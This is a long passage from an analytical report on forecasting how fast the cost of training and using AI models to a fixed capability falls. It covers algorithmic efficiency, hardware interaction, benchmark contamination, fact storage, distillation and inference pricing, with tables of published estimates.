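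The choice of test also increases the measured contribution of better data. Filters that select clear, informative English prose help with multiple-choice questions about facts, and Patel and Han expect programming tests to give quite different numbers. One reader objected that they should have compared the models by how well they predict text, the usual measure for pre-training. They had a sound reason not to, because the training data varied and no fixed text would be a neutral standard. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used fixed texts and found faster progress, about 3x a year. They couldn't separate data quality from algorithms either, so their result is consistent with a large role for data, but it suggests that Patel and Han's small experiment misses a good part of the total progress.

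Ho isn't convinced that data explain all of the progress, because some studies that try to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on another model's outputs still find rapid progress. Another possible explanation he gives is a small number of inventions whose gains increase with the size of the training run.

Small developers can benefit immediately from better public data, such as UltraFineWeb, because anyone can use it. Leading companies also pay for private data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, each have revenue of around $1 billion. Efficiency gains that depend on private data reduce the FLOP in a training run, but the formula for computation leaves out the cost of the data. Gains from filtering are also limited, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web archive.

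### The estimates side by side

The table converts each central estimate into a yearly factor and a halving time. Percentages in brackets give the type of interval. Ranges without a percentage show the spread across model families or, for Patel and Han, one standard deviation.

| Study | Domain | Period | Method | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification at AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | Retraining to a fixed score | 1.7x | 16 months |
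| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification on ImageNet | To 2022 | Scaling law with time term | 2.5x (95%: 1.4–8x) | 9 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, first version | Language-model loss | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time term | 2.7x (95%: 1.8–6.3x) | 8.4 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, peer-reviewed version | Language-model loss | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time term | 3.9x (90%: 2.1–12x) | 6.1 months |
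| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 38 benchmarks | To 2025 | Capability score against computation | 6x (1–50x) | 4.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | 38 benchmarks | To 2025 | Capability score against computation | 9x (3–40x) | 3.8 months |
| MIRI, median level | Index of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Lowest computation at each score | 16x | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Index of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Lowest computation at each score | 57x | 2 months |
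| Patel and Han, recipes and data together | Ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | Retraining at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57x (1.49–1.65x) | 18 months |

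## Whether hardware and algorithmic gains can be multiplied

Each study in the table above expresses algorithmic progress as a single yearly factor. A forecaster who multiplies that factor by the growth in price-performance assumes that the factor applies to runs of every size, on old chips and new ones, and that it would stay the same if chips stopped improving. There is evidence against each assumption, and some of it is strong enough to move a forecast by years.

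### Many small gains and one large one

The rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues originally estimated implies a total gain of about 22,000x. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, in which they took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or rival version. They measured each component's contribution by how much more computation the model needed after the swap to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

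| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the normalisation step, which keeps numbers in a stable range | Before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67x |
| Encoding of word order | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| Activation function, a simple curve applied inside each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
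| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09x |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | Any of three common ones | Under 1.05x |

Each change alone improved training efficiency by less than 2x. All the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer from its predecessor, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Some inventions are hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other studies: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3x for better training data, and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gives 76x, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

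### Why a gain can grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues then trained two kinds of network at many sizes. One was the modern transformer, with up to 29 million parameters. The other was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017, which reads text one token after another. For each kind they fitted a curve to the best loss, L, that a given amount of computation, C, could achieve:

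L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training on this text can remove. A was 86.2 for the transformer and 39.7 for the LSTM. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as the training run grows.

The compute-equivalent gain follows from asking when the two networks reach the same loss:

39.7 × C_LSTM^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C_transformer^(−0.093)

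Solving for the LSTM's computation gives a constant times C_transformer^(0.093/0.067), or C_transformer^1.39. Dividing by the transformer's own computation gives the gain:

Gain = constant × C_transformer^0.39

The gain over the LSTM therefore rises about 2.4-fold each time the transformer run grows tenfold. If the two exponents were equal, the power of C_transformer would be zero and the gain would be the same at every size, as the cost formula assumes.

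The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The gain is about 77x when extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017. This dependence on scale may be one reason why earlier estimates of the transformer's gain, such as 7.2x and 61x, differ so much.

A second scale-dependent gain comes from the way developers divide computation between parameters and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in computation into parameters. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching from the first rule to the second reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.2 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP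 and 3.7 for one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. The calculation assumes that developers followed the first rule and then the second, which nobody outside the companies can check for many models.

At that 2023 budget, the move from LSTMs to transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule gives a 352x gain. Chinchilla scaling adds a factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360x. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, counted in halvings. Data, tokenisers and smaller inventions might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and the 22,000x.

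### The baseline decides the rate

Suppose developers train a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size, using more computation for each one but no new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how fast algorithms would seem to improve if training computation grew about 4.1x a year, as it has for notable models. Compared with LSTMs, efficiency would seem to grow by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs get larger. The gain over ordinary transformers is 2x for every model in the series, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

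Both rates are correct, but a cost forecast needs the one measured against the model being reproduced. GPT-4 is already a transformer, so switching to transformers can't make it cheaper to reproduce. But a yearly factor fitted to data from 2012 onwards includes the gain from that switch, which increased as budgets grew.

Without the switch, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues count between 2017 and 2023 multiply to about 9.6x (3.7 × 2.6). Over six years that is 1.46x a year, a halving time of 22 months. Combined with Scharre's hardware rate, a thousandfold fall in cost would take 117 months instead of 63.

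This calculation is probably too pessimistic for GPT-4 because it leaves out better data, refinements after pre-training and everything invented since 2023. It is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's rate of 8.6x a year at GPT-4's benchmark score, which covers 2023 to 2025, long after the transformer had become standard. However, the two results measure different things, since Gundlach and colleagues looked only at pre-training loss.

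### What a small budget gains

A rate of algorithmic progress measured on the largest training runs overstates the progress for small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency may have improved only 20-fold since the LSTM, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. At that size, hardware would have contributed more than algorithms, the reverse of the GPT-4 example.

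Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) draws a similar contrast, using an earlier version of the same results. With budgets growing as they did between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With every run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. If hardware also improves at Scharre's rate, cost falls a thousandfold in about 55 months at the faster pace and about 85 months at the slower one. Even the 155-fold gain came almost entirely from the move to transformers.

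At the example rate of 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP costs about two cents and one of 10¹⁸ FLOP about $2. The $50,000 budget buys 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, more than Gundlach and colleagues take as a notable model's budget in 2023. A small company can therefore get most of the scale-dependent gains that leading developers got a few years ago. The correction matters much more for a student who wants to train a tiny model for a few dollars, and a forecast for that student should use a rate measured on tiny models. One source of such rates is public speedruns, in which people compete to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible.

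Some gains may instead shrink as training runs grow. Forethought cites work which found that data filtering helps at low levels of computation but helps less in larger runs, until it is best not to filter at all. If so, a rate measured at the frontier would understate how much filtering helps on a small budget. Patel and Han also expected filtering to help small models most, but the runs in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* were too small to test this.

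### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the fitted curves to runs about 100,000 times larger. Small errors in the exponents grow a lot over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485x to 35,860x. That range extends well above the 22,000x they set out to explain, so the near match between 3,360x and 22,000x isn't strong confirmation.

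The LSTM's exponent is the less certain of the two. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might have made the LSTMs improve faster with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried one alternative, a two-layer LSTM, which scaled worse than the single-layer version they used. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs, but earlier studies of translation and other tasks found that architecture hardly changed the exponent.

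The changes made to transformers after 2017 showed almost no scale dependence when tested together. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components and found an exponent of 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one. They treat the difference as negligible. Taken at face value, the difference would raise the modern transformer's advantage by about 11% for each tenfold increase in computation, or nearly double it between 10¹⁶ FLOP and the 2023 budget. The effect is still far smaller than the one found for the LSTM. Assuming a constant multiplier for this kind of refinement therefore looks reasonable for someone reproducing a recent model.

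Multiplying the gains may be less reasonable for inventions the experiments left out. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes to training data, and they took a constant 2x gain for mixture-of-experts designs from the literature. Forethought points to two other studies in which that gain grows with the size of the training run. One estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20x at only 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but if the gain does grow with scale, large runs have benefited more from recent inventions than the tests on the retro transformer suggest.

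### Improvements that overlap

Even at a fixed size, separate gains don't always multiply. From the retro transformer to the modern one, the product of the gains from individual ablations was 3.55x, but the measured overall gain was 1.33x. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a modern transformer to a modern car. A Ford Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car isn't built for it. Someone who tested every part by swapping in an old one would therefore overrate each modern part. Developers have likewise tuned the modern transformer around its current components, so swapping one out hurts performance more than lacking it did in the original design.

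The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33x estimate comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7x for the same change, much closer to 3.55x. For the whole path from the LSTM, however, comparing individual runs gives 5.9x, even further below 21.7x.

This is mainly a risk for a forecaster who builds an algorithmic rate from a list of inventions. Using 21.7x when the actual gain is 7.9x makes the run look 2.7 times cheaper than it is and, at the combined rate in the GPT-4 example, brings the forecast date forward by about nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, like MIRI, measured the performance of complete models, so their rates already account for any overlap between inventions.

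### Old and new solvers on old and new computers

Whether chips and algorithms multiply with each other is a separate matter. Let H be the gain from new chips when they run the old method, and A the gain from the new method on old chips. The total gain is then:

Total = H × A × I

The interaction factor, I, is 1 if the two gains are independent. If I is 2, the new method and the new chips work better together than apart, and the date in the GPT-4 example comes 6.3 months earlier. If I is one half, it comes 6.3 months later.

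Measuring I requires running the old and new methods on both the old and new machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They tested SAT solvers, which are programs that try to determine whether any choice of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. They ran old and new solvers on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

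| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer | Added by the new computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 | 118 |

The new computer barely improved Grasp's score but more than doubled MapleSat's. MapleSat, which came 23 years after Grasp, solved four more problems than Grasp on the old computer and 119 more on the new one. The ranking also changed. Grasp beat siege on the old computer but lost to it on the new one, and MapleSat went from the worst of the three recent solvers to the best.

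On average, the old solvers solved 53 problems on the old computer. The new computer alone raised this to 80, and the new solvers alone raised it to 94. Both together raised it to 191, more than the 142 or so expected from multiplying the two improvements.

Fichte and colleagues say they have no good explanation for MapleSat's poor result on the old machine, though they suspect its developers tuned it heavily for modern hardware. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other problems or solvers. The number of problems solved doesn't measure speed, because one unsolved problem may need a few more seconds and another a few more years. The table therefore shows that the gains interact, but it can't be used to calculate I.

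Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured speed directly in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran the best solvers from the start and end of that period on the same modern computer, using two kinds of problem. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under constraints that are all simple sums. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Among problems that both generations of solver could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 9 times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer ones. They also ran old code on an old and a new computer and found that hardware had become about 20 times as fast.

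They inferred total gains of 180x and 1,000x by multiplying these figures. They measured the combined speed-up, from old solvers on the old computer to new solvers on the new one, for only nine selected problems, where it ranged from 33x to nearly 44,000x. The hardware gain also varied, from 16x to almost 47x in one test of a single old algorithm on 33 problems.

Many problems have no meaningful algorithmic speedup to multiply by the hardware gain. Of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day even on the modern computer, while the new solvers typically took under two minutes. According to Koch and colleagues, a better algorithm usually makes a problem solvable first, then algorithms and hardware both speed it up, and once the problem is easy, nearly all further speedup comes from hardware. If training follows the same pattern, algorithmic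 progress towards an old capability target should slow as the target becomes cheap to reach. Nobody has shown that it does, but the possibility is a reason to be wary of assuming that fast algorithmic progress will continue through a thousandfold fall in cost.

How unsolved problems are counted can greatly change the measured rate. Koch and colleagues found that the average speed-up on one collection of problems could range from 37x to over 8,000x, depending on the time limits and penalties they chose. Their own figure of 50x in about 20 years means a doubling every three and a half years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports a doubling every 13 months over 21 years for such solvers with hardware held fixed, citing an analysis by the chief executive of a company that sells one. Hernandez and Brown point out his incentive to show large gains, but they also note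 that the time limit in his tests made the older solvers look faster than they were.

In mixed-integer programming, hardware and algorithmic progress now partly work against each other. Solvers search a tree of possible solutions, and most new methods shrink that tree. New computers mainly offer more processor cores, which let a solver explore many branches at once, but better algorithms leave fewer branches for the extra cores to explore. The interaction was positive for SAT solvers and is partly negative here, so neither result supports a general correction to the cost formula. In the GPT-4 example, the interaction factor, I, would have to reach about 3.7 or fall to about 0.27 to shift the date by a year.

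### Methods that exist because of particular chips

Hardware and algorithmic gains can interact similarly in language models. Suppose a new chip runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and a new training recipe lets a model learn in 8 bits without losing accuracy. Neither saves anything without the other, because the old recipe needs 16 bits and the old chip gains no speed from 8-bit arithmetic, but together they halve the cost. In the formula, H and A are both 1 and I is 2. A forecaster who takes the doubled speed from the chip's specification sheet and also credits the recipe with a 2x gain will wrongly conclude that the cost falls to a quarter.

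Many training methods improve FLOP per dollar instead of reducing the FLOP needed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 inventions used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Sixteen of them belong to its categories for cheaper training steps and for spreading a run over many chips, including 8-bit training, FlashAttention and several ways of dividing a model between processors. Most of the sixteen improve FLOP per dollar, and how much they help depends on the chips and the size of the cluster, so a method for coordinating thousands of chips does little for someone who rents eight.

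### Discovering methods takes computation

Hardware can also affect algorithmic progress more indirectly, because researchers have to test new methods by training models. Barnett estimated the compute used in the published experiments behind each invention. Excluding inventions that needed almost none, this compute grew 2.53x a year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x). If the trend continues, the median invention of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, at a cost of around $2.2 million at the example rate.

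If researchers need ever larger experiments to improve algorithms, a slowdown in chip improvement would also slow algorithmic progress, and the cost formula leaves out that effect. In the GPT-4 example, the delay is 21 months if chips stop improving, and 49 months if the algorithmic rate also drops by a quarter. The quarter is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how strongly the algorithmic rate depends on the hardware rate.

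Barnett's main result suggests that the dependence has been fairly weak so far. About half the inventions in his catalogue used no more computation than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. The original transformer, the most important of these inventions, was also among the cheapest. The experiments behind it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single eight-chip machine, or about $90 of computation at the example rate.

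For these figures, Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. He left out the failed attempts before it and the later tests that showed it worked in large models, and he could not include the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the researchers probably used more computation than they needed, since they would have used it more carefully if they had had less.

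Some algorithmic gains grow with scale, which strengthens the case that discovering them requires large experiments. An invention that saves little in a small run may look like noise there, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some valuable methods might even do harm at small scale. Forethought argues, conversely, that large runs make such methods hard to miss. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's training budgets. Small experiments can reveal this kind of gain, as they did for the transformer, but researchers can't count on them to reveal the next one.

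The computation available for experiments also depends on how much researchers spend, not only on the price of chips. Barnett compares his 2.53x with growth in price-performance of about 1.3x a year, so cheaper computation explains only a little over a quarter of the growth, measured in doublings. Most of the rest must come from higher spending. If chips stopped getting cheaper but budgets kept rising at the same pace, the computation used for experiments would still grow by about 1.9x a year. A fall in AI investment could therefore slow algorithmic progress more than a stall in chip design would. This would also affect a small imitator, because many of the methods it copies come from the companies with the largest budgets. The cost formula has no term for those companies' spending, but its algorithmic rate comes from years when that spending was growing fast.

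## What counts as the same capability

A cost forecast assumes that a later, cheaper model matches an earlier, more expensive one, but whether it does depends on the measure. The two models might predict text equally well, get the same score on a test, or be equally useful for a job. The cheaper model can match the other in one of these ways without matching it in the rest.

### Equal loss, equal score and equal usefulness

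Loss is an average over a whole body of text, so two models can have the same loss even if one is better at predicting code and the other at predicting names and dates. Benchmark scores are closer to what users want, but developers can raise them by training on questions that resemble the test. Usefulness is much harder to measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale for 782 models. Two of the benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work directly, but one influenced the scores of only 11 models and the other only 12.

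A model's place on a general scale can also be a poor guide to how well it does a specific task. For five benchmarks, Zhu estimated each model's ability from its answers to individual questions and compared these estimates with the general scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10.

Zhu also looked for signs that training data resembled the tests too closely. Ten of the benchmarks link older models to newer ones, because both generations were tested on them. A model trained on a test's questions will score higher on that test than its general ability would predict. Zhu therefore compared models from different release years that had the same overall capability. On six of the nine benchmarks that allowed this comparison, scores differed by release year. Leaked test questions would produce this pattern, though models from different years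 also differ in other ways.

When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks and rebuilt the scale, the order of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the distances between them did. Zhu uses the scale to estimate how fast the price of a given capability falls. If each capability score is treated as exact, removing the benchmarks lowers that estimate from 59% a year to 32%. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance to account for measurement error, it lowers the estimate from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

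How much this matters for a training forecast depends on the method. A forecaster looking for the cheapest model at least as capable as GPT-4 needs only the order of the models, which held up well. The estimate of 6x a year by Ho, Denain and colleagues depends on the distances between models, because it compares yearly gains in capability with the gain from extra computation. The order is also more reliable on a scale that combines many tests. If the target is a score on a single test, a small model trained on similar questions can overtake GPT-4 on that test without overtaking it on any other.

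### Stored facts and reasoning

Some capabilities may be much harder than others to fit into a small model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether newer models know more facts than older models of the same size. A model can learn one compact rule that solves thousands of equations, but it has to store the founding year of an obscure museum because no rule gives it. The experiments Li cites put storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

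Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist, along with a paper, collaborator or other detail to show that the model isn't guessing. Li then took 100 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between September 2023 and June 2026, and fitted this equation:

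Accuracy = β0 + β1 × log10(parameters) + β2 × months

β1 is the gain from size, and β2 is the gain from being released a month later at the same size. Li estimates that β1 is about 0.149, so a model with ten times the parameters gets about 15 percentage points more. On reasoning benchmarks, capability per parameter has doubled about every 3.5 months, the pattern Xiao and colleagues call the Densing Law. If facts followed it too, each month would be worth as much as raising log10(parameters) by log10(2) ÷ 3.5, or 0.086. Multiplied by β1, that predicts a gain of about 0.0129 a month.

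The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Slow progress is still possible. At the upper end of the interval, the number of facts a model of a given size can recall would grow as if its parameters doubled every 14 months, still four times slower than the Densing Law predicts.

Li made the same comparison using developers' published scores on standard tests. The table shows how much models of a fixed size improved each month.

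| Test | Content | Models | Percentage points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Facts | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |

Models of a fixed size gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and almost nothing on SimpleQA, though the SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models. Some of the gain on GPQA Diamond may come from training on similar questions.

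*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found a scoring error and many ambiguous questions in the first version of Li's paper. Li had also used the test to estimate the size of closed models, and correcting these problems cut the estimates for the largest from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review, and Li later revised the paper. However, the flat trend held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, including allowing for differences between developers and between model families. They reused Li's questions and code, so this isn't a fully independent replication. They also point out that the result doesn't refute the Densing Law in general, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover the recall of rare facts.

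Changes in how often models decline to answer could hide some real progress, because Li scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are closed models and aren't included in the trend, but newer open models may also have become more cautious.

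Li measured parameters rather than training costs, which is the main limit on using the result to forecast cost. Training computation depends on both parameters and tokens, so a developer might reduce it by teaching a model of the same size the same facts with less text. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, could also lower the cost. Their training computation depends on the parameters in use, but Li found that total parameters better predict factual accuracy. Such a model can therefore store more facts without a matching rise in training cost.

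If better chips were the only thing reducing the cost of storing facts, with no help from algorithms, the thousandfold fall in the GPT-4 example would take almost 21 years. That is an extreme case, and a model that can search the web needs to store fewer facts. But forecasters shouldn't use a rate measured on reasoning tests if their target is a small model with GPT-4's factual knowledge.

### Learning from a stronger model

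In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the weaker model can copy good solutions instead of discovering them by trial and error. This is one reason estimates of catch-up progress are so high, and it makes the follower's training cost hard to interpret.

Suppose a company downloads an open model with 30 billion parameters and trains it on a billion tokens of a teacher model's answers. The training takes 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $400 at the example rate of 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If the teacher's owner charges $10 per million tokens, the answers cost another $10,000, and the FLOP formula leaves out 96% of what the company pays.

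The company's bill also excludes what others paid. If the original developer trained the downloaded model on 10 trillion tokens, the training took 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $4 million at the same rate. The teacher model may have cost far more. With these made-up figures, the capability appears to cost $10,400, although nobody could have produced it from scratch for anything near that.

A forecast of what a follower will pay can reasonably leave out the teacher's cost, as long as a suitable teacher is available. The owner of a closed model could raise its price, hide the model's reasoning or cut off customers who buy answers in bulk. It is safer to assume that an openly released teacher will stay available, because its owner can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. A forecast for a developer who must work without other companies' models should include the cost of a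 teacher or use a rate that excludes distilled models.

Li's questions can also help look for distillation. Models trained independently almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while versions with the same parameters do so on 30–55% of the questions they both get wrong. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the overlap with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and models from Mistral and Alibaba was 36–50%. Li thinks this points to heavy training on the outputs of several models. This evidence is only suggestive, because many comparisons rest on few shared errors.

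If Li is right about storage, a teacher model's way of reasoning will be easier to transfer to a small student model than its knowledge of rare facts. The student could match the teacher on a mathematics test and still be a much worse source of information.

### Cheap to train, expensive to use

A developer can also save on training by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Suppose one model costs $200,000 to train and one cent per answer. Another gets the same test score after $50,000 of training, but it writes four times as much and costs four cents per answer. The second model saves $150,000 in training but costs three cents more per answer, so it is cheaper overall only up to five million answers. A company with many customers might pass that number quickly.

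Long answers can be very expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3 model, on its high setting, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low total cost. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* compares eight reasoning models on nine tasks. In 21.8% of the pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, by up to 28 times, because the models used very different numbers of tokens.

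The extra cost can shrink as models learn to reason more briefly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by less than the token count did, to about a third.

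### How the price of use has fallen

Prices for using models have fallen quickly, but they reflect other influences as well as training methods. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying each model's token count by its lowest market price. For the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score fell roughly 5x to 10x a year.

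To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any cloud company can offer these, so competition should already keep their prices close to cost. The researchers attribute the faster price fall among closed models to growing competition. The fall in open-model prices, after adjusting for better hardware, gives their algorithmic rate of about 3x a year. The table splits the yearly price fall on two tests this way, measuring competition as the difference between all models and open ones.

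| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Algorithms | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Total | 5.3x | 11.7x |

The hardware factor is probably a little too high. Gundlach and colleagues took Rahman's 30% as a yearly fall in price, which gives a factor of 1.43. But Rahman found that performance per dollar grew 1.3x a year, a price fall of only 23%. With 1.3x, the algorithmic factors rise to about 3.5x and 3.6x. That correction is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% interval for open models on GPQA Diamond runs from 2.2x to 9.6x before any adjustment for hardware.

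Even the algorithmic factor measures savings per answer, so, like the Densing Law's rate, it doesn't belong in a forecast of training costs.

How quickly prices fall also depends on how advanced the capability is. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31x a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7x for the lowest. Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends* found that the price per token fell between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the performance level.

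Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI studied how quickly the cost of matching an AI capability falls as the capability ages. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on their work, gives an average fall of 13x a year since 2023 across five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 66% a quarter (about 75x a year) when a model first reached a new level, but 32% a quarter (about 4.7x a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a level may charge a premium until competitors arrive, though they didn't test this. If they are right, much of the early fall comes from lower profits rather than savings in computation. Either way, a rate measured on new capabilities would overstate how fast the cost of a capability as old as GPT-4's is falling.

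Zhu's estimates are more conservative. The per-token price of a given capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval of 10% to 59%. List prices for individual models fell only about 7% a year, and the rest of the decline came from better models entering at similar prices. Half of the decline occurred in two months of 2025, and Zhu found none from January to July 2026.

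Zhu couldn't establish any decline when measuring per completed task, and withdrew a result from an earlier version of the paper. Three ways of building the index gave yearly changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, and all three intervals included zero. The main problem is that the token counts came from a single round of measurements in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months.

This is compatible with Emberson and Roodman's findings. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while they follow the cheapest way to reach each score, and Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest options. Their question is more relevant to a forecast about a small budget, because a developer short of money would look for the cheapest option. But a fall in the price per token doesn't prove that finished work has become cheaper by the same amount.

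### Writing down the target

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, defines "expenditure at fixed score" as the least anyone has to spend on running a model to reach a chosen score. The measure has no finite value if the model can't reach that score at any price. A training forecast similarly needs to specify a score, along with a limit on spending per answer. Otherwise a developer can keep cutting the training budget and compensate with longer reasoning.

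For the GPT-4 example, a usable target might be a model that matches GPT-4's accuracy on 500 science questions, costs no more than one cent per answer and has no access to web search. The questions should be new and private, so that nobody can train on them. If the model has to replace GPT-4 as a source of information, the target should also include a score on rare facts, and the forecast should use the later of the dates when the two scores are reached.

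The target should also specify what the developer may start from. One version could allow any openly released model as a starting point or teacher and count payments for a teacher's answers towards the $50,000. Another could require training from scratch without a teacher's outputs. A developer might need only a few weeks of fine-tuning under the first version but would have to pay for the whole pre-training run under the second, so the forecast dates could be years apart even with identical trends in chips and algorithms.

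## How wide the range of dates is

Every input to the cost formula is an estimate, and errors in different inputs affect the date differently. The example is again GPT-4, with a starting cost of $50 million, a budget of $50,000 and hardware price-performance that doubles every 25.2 months.

### Errors in the starting cost and in the rates

Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's starting cost is $30 million to $90 million. Each factor of two in starting cost shifts the date by one combined halving time, which is 6.3 months here. The date is therefore 4.6 months earlier at the low end of the interval and 5.3 months later at the high end.

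An error in a rate accumulates with every halving. The table shows the wait in years for five algorithmic rates.

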